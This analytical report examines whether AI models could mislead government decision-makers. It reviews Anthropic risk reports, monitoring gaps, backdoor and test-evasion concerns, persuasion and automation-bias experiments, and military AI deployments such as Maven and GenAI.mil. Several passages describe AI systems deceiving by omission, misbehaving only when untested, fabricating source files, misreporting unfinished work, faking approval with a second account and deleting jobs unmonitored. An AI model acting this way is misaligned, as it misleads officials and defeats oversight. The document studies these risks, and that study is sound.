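| Condition | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broad data access | Partial | The model must have material to choose from, but Anthropic doesn't specify access across agencies |
| Persistence across tasks | Full | The slant has to recur over many interactions |
| Authorship of finished products | Partial | Choosing what officials see may be enough, even if people write the final text |
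| No independent corroboration | Partial | Anthropic expects the people operating the model to catch some misbehaviour |
| Closeness to top-level briefings | Full | The model deals with key decision-makers as well as their advisers |

### Why the copies don't need a shared memory

Copies of a model share the same dispositions, so a slant can recur without any stored memory. If training has made the model tend to prefer the alarming reading, and 200 officials separately ask it to summarize reports on a rival's missile forces, most of the summaries will favor that reading.

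In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that copies of the model would find it hard to spread a complex plan to hundreds of others within a few days, because they would have to send it as text through channels that employees or automated monitors watch. This defence is less useful against a tendency that the copies already share, because they can act on it without sending each other messages.

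Copies of a model that share a tendency may still invent conflicting details, so they can mislead more easily through emphasis and omission than through an elaborate false story. The core of Anthropic's case is that a tendency present in everything the model does should also appear in testing. If a model has to mislead people in many unrelated conversations, the company expects its tests to reveal the goal behind that behaviour.

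The argument is weaker if the model misbehaves only in certain circumstances. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Such a model might behave well in every test and badly in most real conversations.

### The arithmetic of getting caught

Suppose officials have a 1% chance of noticing any one slanted item, independently of the others. The chance that 200 slanted items all go unnoticed is then 0.99^200, or about 13%. For 10 items the chance is about 90%, for 100 items 37%, and for 500 items less than 1%. So even quite poor checking will probably expose a model that has to slant hundreds of items.

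However, officials might notice a slanted item but take it for an ordinary mistake. If they recognise only one in ten noticed items as deliberate, the chance of exposure per item falls to 0.1%. There is then about an 82% chance that nobody recognises the deception in any of the 200 items.

The assumption of independence may also fail, because the same people tend to check the same kind of item and miss the same things. Suppose the slant is equally likely to concern a subject officials can check, where they notice 2% of slanted items, or one they can't check at all. The average detection rate is still 1%, but all 200 items now pass about 51% of the time, because in half the cases officials can't catch any of them.

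Links between items can also help the defender. Once officials catch one misleading item, they can recheck the rest. And 200 summaries that all lean the same way form a pattern that somebody could find by comparing them with what human analysts wrote from the same sources.

The pilot report explains that Anthropic thinks a handful of unambiguous detections would be enough, because the company could then modify the model heavily, watch it much more closely or remove it from important work. This is convincing for models that Anthropic runs for its own staff. Inside a government, the person who notices the problem has to persuade someone with the power to withdraw the model, and that can fail, as it did with the warnings about Curveball.

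### Three reasons for thinking the risk is low

Anthropic gave three reasons why Claude was unlikely to sabotage government decisions, and rated how much reassurance each provides. It lowered two of the ratings between October and February.

| Reason | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of consistent propensity | Strong | Strong |
| Restricted use by governments | Strong | Moderate |
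| Monitoring | Moderate | Weak |

**Lack of consistent propensity** means Claude doesn't seem to have goals that would lead it to regularly mislead officials. In February, Anthropic thought this was "largely sufficient to rule out risk" from Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model.

The direct evidence for this is thin. It consists of what Anthropic calls "a few very lightweight assessments" of how its models might behave in government information work. These were part of an automated audit, in which one AI model tests another in simulated situations. Anthropic relies mostly on more general evidence. Its broader tests of Opus 4.6 found no dangerous hidden goals, and earlier Claude models had shown no sign of any despite wide use.

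Anthropic has also tried to create badly behaved models on purpose. Its *Sabotage Risk Report*, also on Opus 4.6, says that models trained to lie about certain subjects readily admitted it when pressed. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and needed a further round of intensive training to stop it from confessing. These results suggest that a competent liar is unlikely to emerge by accident, though the models tested were less capable than Opus 4.6. The results are less reassuring about deliberate sabotage, since the extra training did make the model keep its secret more reliably.

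Anthropic makes a separate model, Claude Gov, for classified government work. In February 2026, the main version of Claude Gov was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with light extra training to make it refuse fewer requests. Anthropic ran the automated audit on it, using a somewhat simpler setup than for its latest public model, and found little or no change in deception or sabotage.

Claude Gov was, however, significantly more willing to help with tasks that would normally count as misuse, sometimes beyond what Anthropic had intended. It also remarked less often that it might be in a test. Anthropic had seen the same thing in another model with reduced refusals, and thought that model probably still recognised tests about as often but mentioned it less. This matters because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual.

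Anthropic audited Claude Gov and concluded that there was no specific reason to worry about sabotage. The audit is fair evidence that the extra training didn't make the model more deceptive in general. It is much weaker evidence about how the model behaves in intelligence work, because the published summary describes no test in which Claude Gov reported on a foreign adversary.

Anthropic's main caveat is about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and that appear only under particular conditions. The company had seen no successful attack of this kind and thought one unlikely to succeed. But it has limited visibility into how governments use Claude, so it can't easily build tests realistic enough to be confident of catching a backdoor.

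A backdoor would also weaken the argument that tests would catch frequent misbehaviour, because a model could mislead officials every day and never do so in Anthropic's tests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic drew some reassurance from testing on records of real work inside the company, which gave rare misbehaviour more chances to appear, but those records presumably look very little like a classified assessment of a rival's missiles.

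Under **restricted use**, Anthropic argued that governments, especially legislatures and other high-level bodies, adopt new technology cautiously, and that AI models lacked a public reputation for high reliability. In October the company wrote that this caution "will prevent" the very wide adoption that decision sabotage requires. In February it wrote that this caution "likely will prevent" adoption that gives a model great influence.

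This is probably the weakest of the three arguments, even though Anthropic gave it a higher rating than monitoring. Anthropic has publicly listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses in US national security. A government's overall caution is also a poor measure of the risk, because a model could have great influence by drafting the few pages that leaders read.

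Governments may adopt AI for intelligence work without much help from cautious institutions. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* reported in September 2026 that government officials had used Claude to automate daily intelligence reports. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI increasingly lets a single government employee or contractor automate work that once took teams of analysts. The surveillance cases Anthropic found all involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not its most powerful ones.

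Anthropic gave monitoring the lowest rating because it can't watch its customers nearly as closely as its own staff. It still thought a government's operators would have a fairly good chance of noticing sabotage, either in the model's visible reasoning or because its recommendations were clumsy or inexplicable. The explanation is the same in both reports, so the lower rating doesn't seem to reflect new facts about governments.

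The phrase "clumsy or inexplicable" may understate how plausible misleading intelligence can look. An analyst would probably notice a recommendation that made no sense, but could miss a coherent summary that misleads by omission.

Even inside Anthropic, the monitoring has large gaps. According to the cybersecurity blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's automated monitors checked all of some kinds of internal traffic but as little as 0.02% of others. People then reviewed about 50 suspicious cases a week. In one incident, an unmonitored AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were missing.

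### How the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". Its April report on Mythos Preview left out the government pathway because only a small group of outside customers had access to that model. The Risk Report of August 2026 included the pathway again, renamed "undermining decisions within major governments".

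Anthropic had also changed which behaviour it counted. Its February description of the threat included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The April report excluded honest mistakes but counted some unintended harm from the model's misbehaviour. According to Mowshowitz, the August report also excludes honest mistakes. A model that alarmed a president because it misread an intercept would therefore fall outside the analysis.

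The August report raised the overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The most important came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models with internet access, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, which ran without its normal safeguards. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets online.

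In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to fake someone else's approval. This is a small example of a model inventing its own corroboration, though it had nothing to do with governments.

Anthropic raised the rating as a precaution, although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low", as the cybersecurity post notes. The higher rating is therefore poor evidence that the company had become more worried about governments in particular.

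*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes through the August argument claim by claim. The most important claim is that Claude is unlikely to be good at misbehaving in secret. If that is true, never having seen a certain kind of misbehaviour is decent evidence that it isn't happening. Many of the other claims depend on this one. The post calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy", but says this may be unavoidable when the subject is unknown risks.

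For use inside Anthropic, the company argues that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that some attempts would be monitored, that monitors would catch at least one, and that the company would then fix the problem. For outside customers, it argues instead that they use its models less and more conservatively. But low usage is little comfort if some of the models' output goes into the reports that a head of government reads.

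### What the reviewers and critics covered

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, independently reviewed the pilot report, and Anthropic published that review alongside one by its own staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a different part of the February report, on whether Claude could automate research. METR found that Anthropic's conclusion in that section rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

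In February and March 2026, a METR staff member also spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. That work helps show whether Anthropic would notice misbehaviour on its own systems, but not whether an intelligence agency would.

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for disclosing so much and agrees that a severe fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely at present, but he says he would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium". He also notes that the trust that could have requested an outside review of the August report didn't. He more or less admits that his rating is a general impression, and he doesn't assess the government pathway separately.

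One of his reasons is that Anthropic missed something it should have seen. In one of its tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. This is a fair reason to doubt claims that "we would have noticed".

He also rejects the claim that ruling out eight pathways rules out nearly everything else, and he finds many of the pathways "cartoonish" because of the villainy they require. He argues that in most recent accidents at AI companies, the models caused harm while pursuing another goal.

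That criticism applies well to governments. A model that had learned to please its readers might exaggerate a threat because officials already believed in it, without any plan to influence policy. Anthropic states in the pilot report that it doesn't consider such flattery a contributor to its risk pathways. Anthropic may well be right that flattery alone rarely leads to catastrophe, but the Iraq case suggests that a source who confirms what people already suspect can do a lot of damage.

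Anthropic's argument that few people would have a motive to plant misalignment has a similar problem. Mowshowitz points out that someone might plant a flaw for a limited purpose and accidentally cause something much worse. For instance, a rival state might want a model only to play down that state's military build-up, but the model might leave officials badly wrong about the state's intentions.

### The evidence that would undo the argument

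The February report lists the claims its reasoning depends on and gives examples of evidence that would cast doubt on each. One claim is that no major government relies heavily on Claude in a way that would let Claude heavily influence high-stakes decisions. Credible evidence that any language model has such a role in a major government that also uses Claude would cast doubt on this claim.

Including other companies' models makes sense because a government that already lets one model shape its most important decisions has shown that its institutions aren't too cautious to rely on AI this way, and it could switch to Claude later.

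Such evidence would mean that Anthropic could no longer count on restricted use, though it wouldn't mean that a model had misled anyone. Unless the company investigated further, its case would then rest on Claude's apparent lack of bad intentions, with only weak monitoring in case that judgement was wrong.

Anthropic might not find out that this had happened. The trigger in the October version was that someone had "credibly reported" this kind of reliance, while in the February version it was that Anthropic had gained credible evidence of it. Neither trigger helps much if the reliance is classified.

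Another listed condition could be easier to meet. Anthropic would have to reconsider its argument if a new model were deployed where a pathway clearly applied and fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of its behaviour. That seems quite possible on a classified network, though no public data confirms or rules it out.

The report also doesn't define "heavily". A model that drafts every page a leader reads might have far less influence than one that drafts a paragraph a week, if the leader distrusts the first model and asks for the original sources. Influence depends on how readily people accept what a model tells them, which Anthropic's analysis doesn't measure.

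## Experiments on whether AI advice changes people's judgement

To measure how far people act on an AI model's advice, researchers typically have some participants make a decision with that advice and others with neutral advice or none, then compare their choices. If the researchers secretly tell the model to push a bad option, the difference in choices measures the deceptive adviser's influence.

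The most common tests of AI influence are automated and don't involve people, according to *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. In some of them, a model talks to a simulated user. Such tests can show that a model tries to mislead, but not that a person would believe it.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes the experiment that most resembles a deceptive model advising an official. Participants made fictional business decisions based on more material than they could absorb without a model's help. Anthropic told some versions of the model to steer participants towards the wrong decision without looking suspicious, and varied how aggressively those versions tried. A control version didn't try to influence anyone.

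People who used the most aggressive version made the right decision less often, but they were also more suspicious of the model. Many noticed what it was doing, or found out when they checked its work. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect, so chance could explain any difference in people's decisions.

This is only weak evidence that a model can't influence people much without being detected, because the experiment was small and small experiments often miss modest effects. Suppose each group had 50 people and a subtle model cut the share of right decisions from 80% to 70%. The difference would be statistically significant only about one time in five. An effect of that size could still matter if the model advised officials every day.

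Anthropic also noted that some participants seemed to accept the advice without scepticism, so apathy or excessive trust might explain their mistakes better than skilful manipulation. Even a clumsy model can mislead a busy official who doesn't check the sources. The models in this research, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were far weaker than current ones. Anthropic's February 2026 tests of government information work had no human participants.

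A later experiment found more influence and less suspicion. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people imaginary problems about money or emotions, such as choosing a product or resolving a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI agents and then rated them again. The first agent tried to help them, the second had a hidden aim, and the third had a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

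In the financial problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases after talking to the agent with only a hidden aim, compared with 28% after talking to the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%.) In the emotional problems, the figures were 42% and 13%. The hidden aim therefore added between 26 and 33 percentage points.

The psychological tactics didn't increase the rate of harmful switches, but they seemed to make the agent easier to spot. In the financial problems, 29% of people who talked to the agent that used these tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the agent with only a hidden aim. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about this directly, so more people may have noticed without mentioning it. Still, 87% of people who discussed financial problems with the agent with only a hidden aim found it helpful.

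It isn't clear why a plain hidden aim worked so well in the later experiment when Anthropic's subtler models had no detectable effect. Having documents to check the model against may have protected Anthropic's participants. The later experiment also used hypothetical choices, and people may argue less with a friendly assistant when a mistake has no consequences for them. Officials assessing a rival's missiles would presumably take more care, though they might also have less time.

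### Accepting a machine's wrong identification

Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias. People make errors of commission when they act on a machine's wrong output, and errors of omission when they miss something because the machine didn't alert them to it. Most of the experimental evidence from national security is about errors of commission.

In the largest such experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation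 was right, and also varied whether they described the teammate as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. Their chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the same holds in governments, the riskiest period may come when officials have used AI enough to feel comfortable but haven't yet seen it fail.

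These percentages include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they aren't error rates. The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone close to guessing has good reason to defer to a well-tested adviser.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide. After statistical adjustment, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in about 8% of the rounds where they received it, and the public did so in about 18%. (The unadjusted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, seem to be lower because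 they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right.)

The gap between the cadets and the public remained after the researchers adjusted for the cadets' greater knowledge of AI and much better performance at the task (77% in practice, against the public's 52%), so something else about the cadets probably mattered too. Kahn and colleagues suggest it could be the cadets' training but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. The two surveys were also three years apart.

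Even 18% could be too low for intelligence work, because every participant looked at the aircraft and gave an answer before seeing the advice. An analyst who asks a model to summarize 500 intercepts has no earlier answer to stick to. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, and a deceptive model might mislead mainly by leaving things out.

The cadets gave more weight to advice from a tested adviser, which is sensible with an honest tool but could help a deceptive model. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. A model that was accurate about everything except one adversary would pass most tests and earn the same trust.

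Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A deceptive model would therefore benefit from being right almost all the time.

People can also trust machines too little. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A leadership that already feared an attack might dismiss an AI's reassuring output in the same way.

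The experiments also help show why it matters how many people review a model's text before a leader sees it. Suppose three reviewers each let a false claim through 8.3% of the time, the cadets' rate. If they judge independently, the claim gets past all three about once in 1,750 attempts, or about once in 166 at the public's rate of 18.2%. But if the second and third reviewers trust the first, the claim gets through as often as it would with one reviewer.

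### Persuasion by conversation

Participants in the aircraft experiments could often see the right answer for themselves. An adversary's intentions are harder to check, and forming a view of them is more like forming a political opinion. Experiments on persuasion are therefore a better guide to how a model might change that view.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies for Google DeepMind that tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some then discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group read cards that presented one side more favourably. The comparison therefore shows what a conversation adds to the effect of biased text, which is roughly the difference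 between a leader questioning a chatbot and reading a slanted report.

Both versions of the model had a covert goal. The researchers told one to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and told the other not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

On public policy, both versions changed people's views more than the cards did and persuaded more of them to sign a petition. The two versions did not differ significantly. Neither significantly increased donations to a related cause, so people may have been more willing to change their opinions than to give money. But on investments, both versions made people more willing to stake a cash bonus on their chosen strategy.

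The results on health were mixed. The version without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. If persuasion varies this much between topics and countries, it is hard to predict how it would work on senior officials discussing a foreign army.

Looking for manipulative language would be a poor way to identify a persuasive model. In the policy conversations, 30% of replies from the version given manipulative instructions contained at least one of the tactics the researchers tracked, compared with 9% from the other version, but the two were about equally persuasive. More generally, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of these tactics didn't consistently predict whether the model succeeded.

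Facts may persuade people more than emotional pressure does. Akbulut and colleagues summarize large experiments, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, in which the amount of factual information in a model's replies affected persuasion more than the model's size or how well it tailored its message to the person. Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that models also persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Other research has found that models can be more persuasive than people paid to persuade.

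A model with access to classified reports would have many facts to choose from. It could describe six real troop movements that fit an attack and leave out four that suggest an exercise. An official who checked the six would find that they had all happened. Broad data access would therefore help the model persuade its readers as well as keep its story consistent.

The Google DeepMind studies measured people's views right after the conversation, so they don't show whether the change would have lasted a week, or whether it would have lasted through a briefing from someone who disagreed. A model that officials consulted every morning could repeat its argument, but the officials would also have more chances to hear the other side.

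Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request. Such refusals would offer little protection against a deceptive model, because they depend on the user asking for something plainly harmful. A request to summarize reports on missile deployments would not trigger them.

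### Agents that report work they haven't done

A model can also give its user a false account of its own work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested for this in 11 models working as agents that used tools such as file readers and web search. They set 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and made the tasks impossible to complete as asked, for example by disabling the tool for opening a file or asking for a document that didn't exist.

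The researchers score a task's success twice, once from the agent's final report and once from the full record of its actions, giving 1 for success and 0 for failure. They count an agent as deceiving its user if the report scores 1 and the record scores 0. An agent that guesses but admits it is guessing counts as honest.

When the file reader was broken, the best model, GPT-4.1, failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases, and the worst, Kimi K2, failed to report it in 97.5%. In other tasks, the researchers left a file with a similar name in the same folder. Most of the models often answered from this file without mentioning the switch, and one did so 90% of the time. When agents couldn't download a document, some wrote a fake version, saved it and carried on as if it were real.

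The models were from 2025, and current ones may behave better. Another AI model, GPT-5, judged the answers and may have made some errors. But the situations were ordinary, and nobody told the agents to lie. Prompts meant to prevent the behaviour reduced it only slightly. Requiring answers in a strict format made it more common, which is worrying because government reports often have to follow a template.

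Most of these agents would not count as deceptive models under the definition used here. They seem to have been trying to look as if they had finished the task, with no aim of their own. But an agent that behaved this way in an intelligence agency could do similar damage. If it couldn't open an intercept, it might invent plausible text and save that as the source. An analyst who checked the agent's summary against this source would find that they matched, because the agent had written both. To catch the fabrication, the analyst would have to start from the system that collected the intercept.

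Games give weaker evidence. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put 38 models in a game where lying was the easiest way to win. Every model lied at least once, and some had as few as two trials. The result shows that many models can lie when a game rewards it, but we can infer little from it about how often they would lie to someone they work for.

*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test framework from Amazon that covers a wider range of behaviour. Its seven categories of risk include deception and "influence operations". The researchers wrote more than 1,000 scenarios with the help of AI agents and tested 11 models on them. Some scenarios involve alliances in which one party knows more than the others, which gives a model a chance to manipulate people. The researchers check both the model's answer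 and its visible reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

They found such behaviour in between 14% and 73% of cases, depending on the model. Newer generations did much better, but Kumarage and colleagues warn that these models may have become better at recognizing tests. No person acts on the answers, so the framework measures what a model attempts but not whether the attempt would work on an official.

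### A hawkish reading without any deception

A model may also exaggerate a threat because it is bad at judging adversaries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Before each move, a model predicted what its opponent would do next. Payne placed the predictions and the actual moves on a scale that ran up to 1,000, which meant all-out nuclear war.

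Gemini 3 Flash overestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 55 points. GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 showed almost no bias in either direction. On the same scale, major conventional operations scored 80 points and nuclear signalling scored 125. If a government assessed a rival using a model with Gemini's bias, it might regularly receive slightly alarming reports, even without any intent to mislead.

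The averages partly reflect whom each model played against. GPT-5.2 was unusually restrained in games without a deadline, so a model that expected normal aggression from it would look too hawkish. Gemini also erred in the other direction, twice predicting restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack. These results are a reason to test a model's judgement of adversaries before relying on it, but they don't show that any model is generally hawkish.

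It may be fairly easy to make a model less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) told a small model to think about de-escalation before it acted, which cut escalation in a wargame by 57%. A short instruction could presumably also make a model more hawkish, and the officials who read its reports might never see the instruction.

### Trained analysts over longer periods

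Some of the best evidence on professionals comes from finance. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate after an AI platform for their field became available. A machine-learning program's forecasts did not get significantly worse, which suggests the problem lay in how the analysts handled the information. They may have trusted false or low-quality text, or used the platform to write reports faster without reviewing them properly.

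The machine-learning program may have accidentally used information from after the forecast date, which weakens the comparison. Still, the study followed professionals doing their real jobs, with money at stake and other sources available, and the platform seems to have made them worse at their work. If a tool that isn't deceptive can do this to financial analysts, expertise alone may not protect intelligence analysts from a deceptive one. Financial analysts, however, eventually see the company's actual earnings and can learn from their mistakes, while intelligence analysts may wait years to learn what an adversary intended, or never find out.

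Research on intelligence work hasn't filled this gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of work on AI and publicly available information, found no paper that evaluated whether AI support made decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated. The survey also criticizes researchers for treating drafted reports as verified.

None of the experiments described here followed trained intelligence analysts for months as they assessed a real adversary using both a misleading model and their usual sources. Such an experiment could find more influence or less than these did. Other sources would help the analysts catch false claims, and months of use would give them more chances to do so. But the analysts might also check less as they came to trust the model, and the slanted reports would accumulate.

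Researchers could run part of this experiment safely. They could give analysts declassified reports about a past crisis, disguise the countries, and have a model slant some of the summaries over several weeks. The analysts would know they were in a study, which would probably make them more careful than usual, but the results would still be more informative than those from a single conversation about a supplement.

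### The position the models held

The grades below cover only the experiments in which a person received a model's advice.

| Condition | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broad data access | Absent | The model dealt with one topic or one set of documents |
| Persistence across tasks | Absent | The experiments tested short encounters, not months of use |
| Authorship of finished products | Absent | The model gave advice and the participant made the decision |
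| No independent corroboration | Absent to full | Participants could see the aircraft for themselves, but those in the Google DeepMind policy studies could not leave the browser window to check claims |
| Closeness to top-level briefings | Full | The person who made the decision read the advice directly, though none was a leader |

Models changed some people's minds even though three of the five conditions were absent. A deceptive model in a government might still need those conditions, because it wouldn't have the help that the researchers provided. They chose the topic, decided what else participants could see and put the model in direct contact with the person making the decision.

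## Maven and the chatbots on military networks

Most participants in the experiments used a model briefly, on a few narrow questions. The US military uses AI far more regularly, through two systems. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence for commanders and helps them choose what to strike. GenAI.mil is a website where Defense Department staff can use commercial chatbots, mostly for office work. Maven handles far more secret intelligence but has many fewer users than GenAI.mil.

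### What Maven brings together

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Maven as a single program that takes in satellite imagery, radar, human intelligence and other data. Staff can click and drag to plan a strike in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. Maven can also suggest targets and help staff decide how to hit them, including how much fuel and which munitions to use.

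A language model does only part of this work. Albergotti reports that models such as Anthropic's Claude scanned documents and supplied Maven with summaries. In the launcher example, image software might spot the vehicles while the language model summarized what people had written about the unit that owns them. The model couldn't remove the launchers from the photograph, but its summary could leave out a report that the unit holds an exercise every autumn.

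Maven has spread quickly. Palantir won a contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, linked the growth to the war with Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

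The military uses Maven for classified work, but the language model can't necessarily access everything in it. A model normally gets only the text that the surrounding software gives it. In a well-designed system, that would be only text the person asking has permission to read. For example, a copy might be given fuel records if it helps a supply officer, or intercepts if it helps an intelligence officer. It isn't clear from public descriptions where these limits lie or whether Maven can reach the CIA's most sensitive files.

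Maven may also be removing some accidental checks. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Separate systems are inefficient, but an analyst who uses two of them may notice when their data conflict. But a merged system can also reveal contradictions that nobody could see before, if it keeps both versions and shows them to someone.

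### Who uses GenAI.mil, and for what

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In its AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, it aimed to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at all classification levels. By the autumn, it had made much more progress on the number of users than on the classification levels.

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon's generative AI portal added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok alongside Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. This clearance excludes most of the raw intelligence a model would need to build a convincing false picture of an adversary. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes Mazol as saying in September that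 the Pentagon also planned to put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks and in its special access programmes, which limit information to a short list of people.

The published user counts are hard to reconcile. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, gave a figure of 1.5 million in June. On 22 September, Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used the platform. Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported an official's count of more than 2 million for a single week. A week's users can't outnumber everyone who has ever used the site, so Mazol's figure was probably out of date or the officials were counting different things.

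The number of regular users matters more for persistence. Mazol estimated that about 500,000 people, roughly one in six of the department's staff, used generative AI nearly every day. Most of them presumably don't write about foreign adversaries. The Pentagon introduced the platform for back-office functions and other tasks, and it promotes ChatGPT on it for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

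GenAI.mil has some features that work like memory. Its version of ChatGPT lets users store files, organise work into projects and create custom GPTs, which are chatbots with saved instructions for a repeated task. If a model helped write those instructions, any slant in them could affect every later use of that custom GPT. But there is no public confirmation that the chatbots on GenAI.mil remember one conversation when they start another.

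It is also unclear how much the models can do on their own. A Pentagon official said early in 2026 that staff had created 100,000 agents on the platform, and a Navy photograph from July shows sailors learning to build them. But another official, speaking anonymously in September, said that users couldn't build agents there, connect other software to the models or use the models inside an email inbox (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The most likely explanation is that many of the 100,000 agents are simple assistants with saved instructions, and that few can act in other systems.

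Some managers now expect their staff to use the models. One official told Vincent that nobody on the team could bring in a product without running it through AI at least once. The rule is probably less risky if staff write their own draft first, as participants in the aircraft experiments did when they answered before seeing any advice.

A shortage of computing power may limit how much the military can use these models. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department didn't have enough and needed to choose models of the right size for each job. A system in which the best models continuously read every incoming report would need a lot of computing power, so the shortage makes it less likely in the near future.

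### How Claude left the classified networks

For the first part of 2026, Anthropic's Claude had an unusually strong position on classified networks. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive wrote on 26 February that Claude was "extensively deployed" across the department and other national security agencies. He listed intelligence analysis first among its uses and said Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

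Anthropic had a commercial interest in sounding important. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and Anthropic's opponent in the dispute that followed, later said much the same. He told reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". The claim is probably true, since both sides agree on it despite their dispute.

Michael's remark comes close to the evidence that Anthropic said would weaken its case about cautious governments. It doesn't quite meet the company's test of whether a model could heavily influence high-stakes decisions, because Claude could have been the only model available and still have done mostly minor work.

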